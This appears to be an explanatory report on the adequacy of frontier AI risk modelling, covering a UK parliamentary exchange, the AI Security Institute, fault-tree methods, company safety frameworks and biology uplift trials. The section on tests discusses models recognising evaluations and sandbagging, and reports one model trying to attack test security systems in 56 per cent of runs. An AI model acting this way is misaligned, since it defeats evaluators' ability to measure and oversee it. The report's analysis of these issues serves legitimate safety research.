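# Are risk models for frontier AI good enough, and what can governments say about where AI is heading?

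## The question, the official answer and the terms

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. Companies and governments use risk models to work out what harm these systems could do. A risk model is an account of how a danger causes harm, with estimates of how likely and how bad that harm would be. On 20 February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, asked the British government in a written question what assessment it had made of "the adequacy of current risk modelling for frontier AI systems".

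The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which oversees AI policy, replied on 5 March. In the four-sentence reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote that the government had set up the AI Security Institute (AISI), its own testing body, to deepen its understanding of frontier AI risks. The Institute works with national security officials and companies to assess and manage those risks, and part of its job is to evaluate them more rigorously and reliably. Narayan added that better science would help the country "navigate the uncertain trajectories that advanced AI could take".

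Mohamed learned who is working on the problem and that the government expects its evidence to improve, but not whether the risk models are good enough. Narayan named no risk model, gave no standard for judging one, and did not say whether anyone in the department had carried out the assessment in question. He did say that the Institute has to make evaluation "more" rigorous, which presumably means it is not yet rigorous enough, but he did not draw that conclusion himself.

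Some of this is typical of written answers. *Iqbal Mohamed*, a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, lists fourteen questions about AI that Mohamed put to the department that day. Twelve received one of two stock replies, word for word, but the question on risk modelling got its own answer. The government also has more material than Narayan mentioned. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Dan Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister answering a separate question of the same date, wrote that Narayan's department keeps an AI risk register, which includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI. This doesn't establish whether sound modelling supports the register's entries, which is the issue Mohamed raised.

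### The terms, with a flood as the example

Much of the vocabulary comes from older fields such as safety engineering and flood defence. A town beside a river, with a wall along the bank, can illustrate the terms.

The river is the hazard, the source of possible harm. The harm is what happens to people and things if the river floods, such as drownings, ruined houses or a hospital without power. A river can be a hazard for a century without doing any harm. In frontier AI, a model's ability to find flaws in software is a hazard, and a hospital's loss of its patient records to an intruder is a harm.

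Sources define "hazard" differently. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers could argue that their systems are safe, adopts the engineers' definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that grew out of a summit in Britain in 2023, defines it as an event or activity that could cause harm, so the hazard would be the flood and not the river. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential danger. Under the engineers' definition, a dangerous ability is a hazard from the day a model has it, whereas if a hazard is an event, it is less clear that there is one until somebody uses the ability. This report uses the engineers' definition from here on.

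Risk covers what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Part 1 of the Flood and Water Management Act 2010, which deals with floods and coastal erosion, similarly defines risk as the probability of an occurrence combined with its potential consequences. It lists human health, the welfare of communities, infrastructure and the environment among the things to consider.

Suppose the river has a 1 in 100 chance each year of getting past the wall, and a flood would do £10 million of damage. The average loss is £100,000 a year. Suppose there is also a dam upstream that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of bursting, which would do £1 billion of damage. The average loss is again £100,000 a year. Hardly anyone in the town would treat these as the same risk, because the town could recover from the flood but might not survive the dam bursting. A useful risk estimate therefore gives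 likelihood and severity separately, not only their product. The most serious worries about frontier AI look more like the dam bursting than the river flooding.

The 1 in 100 comes from a risk model. The Local Government Association's *Flood risk and flood risk management* explains that flood risk depends on a source of water and a route for the water to take. An engineer fills in the steps. Heavy rain falls on the hills, the river rises, the water tops the wall, and it runs down the high street into the houses. If rain that heavy comes one year in twenty, and the wall fails in one out of five such storms, the yearly chance of a flood is 1/20 × 1/5 = 1/100. The 1/5 has to be the chance that the wall fails *given the storm*. Using the chance of failure on an ordinary day would make the town look far safer than it is.

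A risk model for AI has the same structure. An attacker might get access to a capable model, get round its safeguards, use it to find a flaw in a hospital's software, break in before the hospital has repaired the flaw, and shut down the systems on the wards. The modeller has to estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it, and then how many patients would suffer and how badly. The flood engineer also has the advantage that everybody knows what a flood is. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* says it is not yet clear which hazardous events an analyst should identify for a frontier AI system.

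An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do under set conditions. In the river example, the equivalent is an engineer measuring the flow at the bridge, or pumping water against a stretch of wall to see if it holds. The risk to the houses also depends on the rain, the streets and who lives on the low ground. Similarly, a high score on a hacking test provides information about one step of the hospital chain, but doesn't show how many attackers would use the model or how quickly hospitals repair their software. Mohamed asked about risk modelling and Narayan replied mostly about evaluation, which is part of what went wrong in their exchange.

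A trajectory is the path that AI capabilities and their effects take over time. The river also has a trajectory, since its floods may grow over fifty years as the climate warms and builders pave the fields upstream. The damage will depend on how many houses people build near the bank in the meantime. A wall that is high enough this year may be too low by 2060.

With AI the change is faster, and it affects even the definition of the subject. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) acknowledged that "frontier AI" was a contested term and used it for the cutting edge of the technology. It also included narrow systems, built for one specific task, in the Institute's scope if their potential for harm is high. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability alone, with no threshold for model size or training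 compute. Its boundary moves with technical progress and with the tools and permissions that people give the systems. This seems the sensible approach. The drawback is that a risk model for "frontier AI" can go out of date, even if nobody made a mistake, because the term has come to mean more capable systems.

### The AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even the three executives. In November 2023 he announced the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. Its first staff came from the Frontier AI Taskforce,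 a research team that the government had announced that April with £100 million in funding.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the new body the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its evaluations were to cover abilities that could help a criminal or a weapon-maker, effects on society such as manipulation and bias, the strength of safeguards, and behaviour that could lead to loss of control, such as an AI system deceiving the people in charge of it or copying itself without help.

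The department was also frank about the Institute's limits. The Institute is not a regulator, does not declare any system safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. Its evaluations might not find the full extent of what a system can do, and there might be "fundamental limitations in the ability of evaluations to assess risks". An earlier government had published this partial answer to Mohamed's question more than two years before he asked it, and it was more candid than the reply he got.

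The Institute changed its name in February 2025. Peter Kyle (2025), then Secretary of State, told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that the word "security" better fitted a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The remit no longer included bias and freedom of speech, and the Institute gained a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. Loss of control stayed in the remit, and Kyle wrote that the country must not ignore the possibility of risks from the models themselves, as opposed to the people who misuse them.

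By mid-2026, the AI Security Institute put its budget at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. It tests leading models before and after release to find out, among other things, how much they help with cyber-attacks, how well their safeguards resist misuse, how reliably they behave as intended, and whether they could carry out AI research or evade attempts to control them.

Developers choose whether to take part in the Institute's testing. Asked about compulsory testing, Narayan (2025) described the work in *Artificial Intelligence* as a "voluntary collaboration" and said that the Institute had tested over 30 models since November 2023. In July 2025, Mohamed asked whether the Institute would get legal powers to audit developers, approve the training of powerful models or shut down unsafe systems. The department replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI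 at the point of use, and offered no such powers. Ministers decline to say which models the Institute has tested, citing commercial and security reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how complete the coverage is.

Events in the autumn of 2026 showed how much the UK's access to new models depends on goodwill. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites September reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. AISI wrote that month that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. In October Narayan confirmed that the Institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence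 of any outcome". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* shows that at the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the Institute's help with evaluation.

MPs keep asking because leading models are improving quickly in tests. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reported that leading models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. On software tasks that take an hour, the rate rose from below 5 per cent to more than 40 per cent in two years. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5,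 had substantially exceeded its earlier estimates of the trend. The Institute cautioned that its set of cyber tasks was narrow and that it could not yet tell whether a new, faster trend had begun.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyber-attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He also cited a letter in which AISI warned that capabilities could outpace human control. Such a count depends on investigators recognising when an attack involved AI. In the most prominent case, an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, 10 Downing Street inferred the use of AI from the attack's speed and nature while the investigation was still going on.

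### Three questions in one exchange

Mohamed asked whether the risk models are sound. Narayan then turned to the uncertain course of AI, which raises the question of whether anyone can forecast it. He also spoke of navigating that course, and so assumed that a government can act sensibly without a sound risk model or a good forecast. Answering one of these three questions settles little about the other two.

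The town by the river shows how one can be good without the others. Its engineer may have an excellent model of today's river but no idea how much rain will fall in 2060. A climatologist may forecast the rain well while nobody has checked whether the wall is hollow. And the council may be right to move the hospital's generators out of the basement even if neither expert can say what will happen, because the move is cheap and a flooded generator would be a disaster.

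Jan and Charbel argue in *A call for better risk modelling* that state-of-the-art risk modelling has severe flaws. The European Union's Code of Practice, which many frontier companies have signed, requires state-of-the-art risk modelling. If Jan and Charbel are right, a company could fully meet that requirement and still have a poor risk model. They were recruiting for the field when they wrote this, about nine months before enforcement was due to begin in August 2026, so they had a reason to stress the flaws.

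Forecasting is also difficult for reasons that better modelling of today's systems would not remove. AI companies increasingly use their own systems to build the next ones, and more capable systems can do more of that work. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, says it is uncertain how far and how fast this will go, and gives reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

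The government has in a sense already said that it acts despite the uncertainty. In another of the 5 March answers, Narayan wrote that it was preparing for emerging risks, "including the possibility of very rapid progress". It can do that without estimating how likely such progress is. Yet in the replies on loss of control he also promised to legislate only where needed, and "on the basis of evidence where any serious gaps exist". The two positions are compatible if preparation requires less evidence than legislation, which is reasonable, just as a council needs less proof to buy sandbags than to clear a street of houses. But Narayan did not say how much evidence either step would take. If the risk models are weak, the evidence needed to justify a law may not appear until harm has occurred.

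## What makes a risk model adequate

Before anyone can call a risk model weak, they need to know what a good one contains and what people want to use it for. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, turned the three parts of risk (what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be) into a formal definition. Each scenario gives a triplet (s, p, x), where s describes the scenario, p is its probability and x measures the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

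R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

The town by the river has two scenarios so far: (the river gets past the wall, 1/100, £10 million) and (the dam bursts, 1/10,000, £1 billion). Kaplan and Garrick rejected the formula "probability times consequence" because it treats these two scenarios as equal. They preferred to add up the probabilities, starting from the worst scenario. The yearly chance of losing at least £1 billion is 0.0001, and the chance of losing at least £10 million is 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101. With more scenarios these points form a curve, which Kaplan and Garrick called the risk.

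Nobody knows the dam's exact chance of bursting. The engineer's best guess may be 1 in 10,000, while she is only 90 per cent confident that it is below 1 in 1,000. Kaplan and Garrick therefore included uncertainty in the risk itself by drawing a family of curves, each with a level of confidence attached. Some critics distrust every list of accidents because it omits the ones nobody has thought of, so Kaplan and Garrick added a category for "other" scenarios and gave it a probability like the rest. The evidence for that probability is thin, mostly that nothing of the kind has happened yet, but leaving the category out would amount to setting its probability at zero.

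### Scenarios and estimates

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call the causal half of a risk model "scenario building" and the half that covers likelihoods and severity "risk estimation". Most of them work at SaferAI, which itself builds AI risk models.

People who estimate risk without scenarios tend to measure whatever is easiest. Touzet and colleagues argue that this has happened with frontier AI, where most published estimates are scores on capability tests. A score covers only one step in the chain of events leading to harm. A risk model has to estimate the harm itself, in units such as deaths or pounds lost, with a probability, and only a scenario can connect the score to that estimate. Scenarios also need estimates if they are to help anyone make decisions. A hospital board could list forty ways to lose its patient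 records and still not know whether to spend its money on backups or staff training.

Safety engineers build scenarios in several ways. A fault tree begins with the harm and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree begins with a triggering event, such as the release of a model without enough safeguards, and branches forwards according to whether criminals adapt the model and, if they do, whether existing defences detect the attack. Nuclear engineers use the two together, with event trees to trace the course of an accident and fault trees to estimate the chance that each safety system fails.

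A bow-tie diagram puts one critical event in the middle, such as people losing control of an AI agent, with the causes on the left and the consequences on the right. It also shows the barriers on each side, such as limits on computing power before the event and a shutdown plan after it. In system-theoretic process analysis, analysts model the system as controllers and feedback, and look for commands that would be unsafe in the circumstances. They can find accidents that arise from how the parts interact, even when no part has broken. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an automated filter that approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory protocol while the human override comes too late.

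The hospital makes a small fault tree. The figures here are invented and cover one year. The harm at the top is that an intruder shuts down the ward systems for more than a day. This happens if the intruder gets in AND the backups fail. The intruder can get in through an unrepaired software flaw (10 per cent) OR with a password that a member of staff has given away (5 per cent). If the two routes are independent, the arithmetic is:

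- OR gate, the intruder gets in: 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145
- AND gate, the backups also fail (20 per cent): 0.145 × 0.20 = 0.029

The yearly chance is about 3 per cent. A new AI model changes the probabilities at the bottom of the tree. If it doubles the chance of success by each route, the yearly chance rises to (1 − 0.80 × 0.90) × 0.20 = 0.056. The extra 2.7 percentage points are the model's uplift, the amount it adds to what attackers could do without it.

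As with the wall in the storm, the 20 per cent has to be the chance that the backups fail once an intruder is inside. If the backups are on the same network and use the same passwords, that chance might be 80 per cent, and the chance of losing the wards would rise to 0.145 × 0.80 = 0.116, four times the first answer. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event defeats two protections that looked separate. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each event changes with the events that lead to it, partly to catch this kind of dependence.

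### Adequate for what?

The hospital can use the same tree to decide where to spend its money, and with the original figures, better backups are the better choice. Halving the chance that the backups fail reduces the yearly risk from 2.9 to 1.45 per cent. Halving the chance of entry through a software flaw reduces it only to 1.95 per cent, because the intruder can still use a stolen password.

Now suppose both entry figures were too low by a factor of three, so the yearly risk is really 8.1 per cent. Better backups would still reduce it more, to about 4 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent for the same improvement in repairing flaws. But if the law capped the risk at 5 per cent, the hospital would wrongly believe it was complying. The same risk model can therefore be adequate for one decision and misleading for another. Mohamed asked whether risk modelling was adequate without saying for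 what use, and Narayan didn't ask him to specify one.

Six tests seem to cover most of what matters. How strict each has to be depends on the decision.

| Test | Ranking safeguards | Releasing a model | Setting a legal limit | National planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of scenarios | The main paths that the safeguards could block | Every path bad enough to stop the release | Every path that counts towards the limit, plus an allowance for unknown ones | Wide, including harms from several companies' models at once |
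| Link from tests to real harm | Right direction and rough size | Valid for this model, with the tools its users will have | Valid, and consistent from one company to the next | Rough |
| Dependence between steps | Which safeguards can fail together | Whether one successful attack defeats several safeguards | As for release, by a method an outsider can check | Which services can fail together |
| Honest uncertainty | Enough to see whether the order could change | A credible upper bound | A range narrow enough to fall on one side of the limit | Broad bands |
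| Sensitivity to safeguards | Essential | Enough to compare full release, restricted release and delay | Enough to show what would bring a system within the limit | Mainly to emergency measures and repairs |
| Speed of updating | When attackers or safeguards change | Before each release and each major upgrade | New figures for each model, by a method that stays stable | At regular reviews, and after a shock |

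A risk model needs to be most precise when it is used to check a legal limit. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). These thresholds differ by a factor of 100, so a modeller whose uncertainty range spans a factor of 1,000 may be unable to rule out either an unacceptable risk or a broadly acceptable one.

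A company deciding on a release can use a less precise risk estimate if it is willing to err on the side of caution. Suppose the regulator would tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious attack, and the top of an honest range of estimates is 1 in 100,000. The company can go ahead without knowing the true figure. If the range includes 1 in 10,000, the company needs more evidence or better safeguards. But this approach depends heavily on coverage, because leaving out scenarios can make the upper bound too low.

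Government planners can accept rougher estimates of probability, because many of their measures help in more than one emergency. Paper records are useful after a cyber-attack, a flood or a power cut, so it makes little difference whether the chance of a cyber-attack is 3 or 8 per cent. But planners need scenarios that no single hospital would look for, such as fifty hospitals failing in the same week because they all bought the same software.

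### The nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) applied these methods to American nuclear power stations. Touzet and colleagues call it the first systematic use of probabilities for reactor accidents, combining fault trees and event trees to estimate the likelihood and consequences of accidents. Critics attacked the study, and two years later the Commission asked seven experts with a wide range of views on nuclear safety to review it.

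In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that its margins of error were too narrow, but could not say by how much. The data were thin, the statistics were poor in places, and the study's analysts had not properly quantified common-cause failures. The reviewers were also not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the study had concluded. They called the study "inscrutable" because its calculations were so hard to follow, which had made it difficult for others to check.

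They nevertheless judged the method sound and wanted the Commission to use it more. They thought the study had shown which kinds of accident mattered most. Small coolant leaks and human error ranked high, and the reviewers complained that the Commission's research and regulation did not reflect this. They advised against calculating absolute probabilities without adequate data, but recommended still using the trees to map how accidents unfold. They added that some people had misused the study to judge whether the risk from reactors was acceptable. One of the seven, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than experience alone had already shown.

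The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary, in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress in January 1979 (Hendrie, 1979). The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a chain of equipment failures and human errors, happened later that year. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the study with identifying key weaknesses behind the accident, and says this restored the study's reputation. The accident supported the study's ranking, though one accident can't confirm a probability. Harold Lewis, who chaired the review, had asked the right question on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*: "how well do you need to know how safe nuclear power is?"

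Nuclear regulators came to use both probabilistic analysis and deterministic requirements, which a plant passes or fails regardless of the estimated probabilities. In the probabilistic analysis, analysts estimate how often the core would be damaged, then the chance that radioactive material would escape, then the effects on people nearby. Under the deterministic requirements, the operator must show that the core would stay intact if a major coolant pipe broke and the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same time. The requirements protect against a badly wrong probability estimate, and the probabilistic analysis finds combinations of failures that the requirements don't cover.

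Touzet and colleagues found some such mixture in all five fields they examined: nuclear power, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarines. The proportions vary a good deal. The US Navy's submarine safety programme does not certify a hull on the basis of probabilistic estimates, because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues want a mixture for AI too, with firm guarantees against the gravest harms, whose probability they say "must" be zero. A probability of zero is too much to ask. Kaplan and Garrick held that safeguards can make a risk as small as we like but never zero, and a reactor that can survive every listed accident could still have one that isn't listed.

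### What AI lacks

Firm guarantees are hard to get for frontier AI because nobody designs a model's inner workings the way engineers design a reactor, where they can use physics to predict what happens when a pipe breaks. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the results improve, and developers can explain little about how the resulting model works. Touzet and colleagues conclude that analysts can't yet draw up a stable list of accidents that such a system should withstand, partly because people use it for so many things and partly because new abilities appear unexpectedly. They place their hopes in AI that people could prove safe, which is still mostly a research programme.

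Engineers can also test a reactor's parts separately. They can open and close a valve ten thousand times, record how often it sticks, and put the figure in the tree. A frontier model has no comparable parts to test one at a time. Reactors change slowly, whereas AI companies replace their leading models within months. Inspecting a valve doesn't make it stick more often, but models may find ways round the rules that developers set for them, and human attackers learn from each failure.

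Nuclear risk modelling started badly too. According to the American Nuclear Society, the search for accident probabilities began early in the Cold War and was frustrating for decades. Kaplan and Garrick rejected the view that probabilities can't be used when data are lacking. They defined probability as a measure of how confident someone is given the available evidence, so with too few data "there is nothing else one can do but use probability".

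This is a good argument for starting to model AI risk, but a less convincing one that the models will improve in the same way. To estimate how often a turbine will trip at one power station, Kaplan and Garrick combine general engineering knowledge, that station's own record and the records of similar stations. Data from thousands of reactor-years can be combined because the stations are alike. It is much less clear which AI systems are similar enough for this. A year without incidents from the previous model is fairly weak evidence about a model that can do things the previous one couldn't.

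AI is easier to study than reactor accidents in one respect, because a tester can run the same AI model thousands of times in an afternoon. These runs produce plenty of evidence about how the model behaves in tests, but almost none about the other steps that lead to harm. Even in cybersecurity, where attacks are common, data on the rare and very costly ones are scarce because many victims keep them private.

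### What the Oxford-led review finds missing

Ziosi and colleagues, a group of 29 led from the University of Oxford, reviewed each stage of risk management for frontier AI and listed the open problems. They deliberately proposed no solutions. Two of them, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, also wrote the paper with Touzet, so agreement between the two works is not fully independent evidence.

The first gap is in deciding how much risk is too much, which should happen before anyone builds a risk model. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI companies mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards and don't specify a probability or an amount of harm. Many also measure only the risk that a new AI model adds to a baseline, which for one company is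 its own previous model and for another is a competitor's. Each release can then appear to add little risk while the total keeps growing.

The evidence linking test results to harm is weak. Ziosi and colleagues found that testers may give a model fewer attempts or weaker tools than its real users will have, and that small changes in wording can alter the results. Few studies have representative numbers of human participants. Evidence on safeguards is also weak, because many are too new to have a record in real use. In one public competition, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Not knowing how often safeguards fail is like not knowing whether the backups in the hospital tree fail one time in five or four times in five.

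Modellers have started to build risk models that trace every step from an AI system's capabilities to harm, including nine for cyber-attacks. Ziosi and colleagues still consider the field to be at an early stage. They say modellers have not yet worked out how to capture the dependence between steps, how to combine test results with incident reports and usage data, or how far to rely on expert judgement where there is no historical data. They also warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is.

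These faults are serious in a model meant to enforce a legal limit, because enforcement requires reliable absolute figures. They matter less in a comparison of safeguards against a familiar crime such as ransomware, where the steps are known and a rough estimate may be enough to rank the options. Even then, the ranking would need better evidence of how well each safeguard works.

A company deciding whether to release a model may judge the risks of cyber-attack, biological weapons and manipulation separately and find each one acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks often don't explain how to add such risks together, or whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model. Public release may also be the wrong time to judge these risks, because companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and outsiders know much less about how they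 make that decision.

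## Capability thresholds as a substitute for risk estimates

AI companies rarely publish an estimate of how likely their models are to cause a disaster. Instead they set capability thresholds and describe in advance the safeguards they will apply when a model's test results reach one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that also tests models, compares published policies of this kind from twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

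Anthropic's original 2023 policy shows why a capability threshold can seem to make a risk estimate unnecessary. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy research group GovAI, the company defined levels of capability and the safeguards it thought would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each level. It promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards for the next level in place before its models reached it. Nobody had to calculate the risk if the company had matched the safeguards to the capabilities correctly.

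### Three companies' frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one covers systems that could stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists when a well-funded team needs one to develop a new weapon. For the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests. It no longer promises to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors do. It argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

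OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, meaning help beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing the model. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the framework largely dated from 2023, and OpenAI's models were by then approaching or crossing its thresholds.

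The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". The company sets them by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it. It also sets alert thresholds, which should give a warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, the company deems its risk acceptable for further development and release.

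All three companies therefore do some of the scenario-building that risk modelling requires. OpenAI, for example, tracks an ability only if it can identify a causal pathway from that ability to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. But the companies mostly leave out the estimates. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the High threshold for biology leaves unclear whether a model has to enable 0.01 per cent of novices or 100 per cent, a 10,000-fold difference.

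### What a test can establish

A company that relies on a threshold assumes that its tests measure the dangerous ability, that this ability is what an attacker lacks, and that the safeguards reduce the harm enough. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the model may be dangerous even though the company has followed its own rules.

Tests are better at proving that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that writes a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) has shown that it can do so, unless it saw the answer in training. When OpenAI's Astra model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing, the company worried that the model had already seen answers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only that summer, and Astra still did far better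 than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A failed test is harder to interpret, since the model might have passed with better tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that in late 2024 the best outside software for running models as agents raised their average success rate on one programming benchmark by almost 40 per cent. Google DeepMind tries to allow for such tools in its tests, but accepts that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its testers do.

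A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which can make the result weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model without a dangerous ability always fails a test for it, while a model with the ability fails 5 per cent of the time by chance. The model without the ability is then 20 times as likely to fail, so a failure is strong evidence of safety. Now suppose that the model with the ability recognises the test half the time and, when it does, fails on purpose. It then fails 52.5 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05). The model without the ability is now only about 1.9 times as likely to fail, roughly a tenth of the earlier ratio, so a failure is much weaker evidence of safety.

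Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could sometimes do it when told to, but it had no evidence of models doing it spontaneously. Anthropic still declines to guarantee that it can keep showing its models to be free of dangerous sabotage, since AI may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI proposes either finding a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model could have scored. Setting that limit requires some idea of how much the model is underperforming, which testers can't observe.

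The same difficulty affects tests of how a model behaves. OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking tasks, along with opportunities to cheat by attacking the security systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging if Astra treated the opportunities as real, but it is much weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in ordinary use if the model identified them as traps.

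### Two experiments in biology

Even a perfect test of a model's abilities would not show whether those abilities lead to harm. Some of the best evidence on this comes from biology, where researchers have compared novices with and without AI. The results for writing laboratory instructions differ a great deal from the results for doing the laboratory work.

The UK AI Security Institute had non-experts write a protocol, a set of step-by-step instructions, for recovering a virus. One group used frontier models and the other had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The Institute scores protocols out of ten, and any protocol scoring below five lacks something essential. Scientists tested some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the scores.

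The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so it doesn't mean the AI group was almost five times as likely to succeed. If 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 1 to 9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives the AI group odds of 0.52, which is a probability of 34 per cent, so they would have been 3.4 times as likely to succeed. The difference between the two ratios is small when success is rare and grows as success becomes more common.

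The laboratory evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

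The participants worked through tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included useless ones. Staff assessed the work without knowing which group each sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

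The trial had too few successes to settle much about the full sequence. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect if AI had doubled a novice's odds of success.

There were some signs that AI helped. On cell growing alone, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis chosen after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a slight hindrance to a large benefit, but it makes a fivefold improvement very unlikely for these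 people, tasks and models.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different steps on the way to a weapon. To continue with the invented figures, suppose one in twenty people with a feasible protocol can carry it out. If AI raises the share with a protocol from 10 to 34 per cent, overall success rises from 0.5 to 1.7 per cent. But the people who needed AI to write the protocol may also be worse in the laboratory. If only one in fifty of the AI group's protocol-holders can carry it out, overall success rises only to about 0.7 per cent. A modeller needs to know how likely people are to succeed in the laboratory given how they got the protocol, and neither study measured this.

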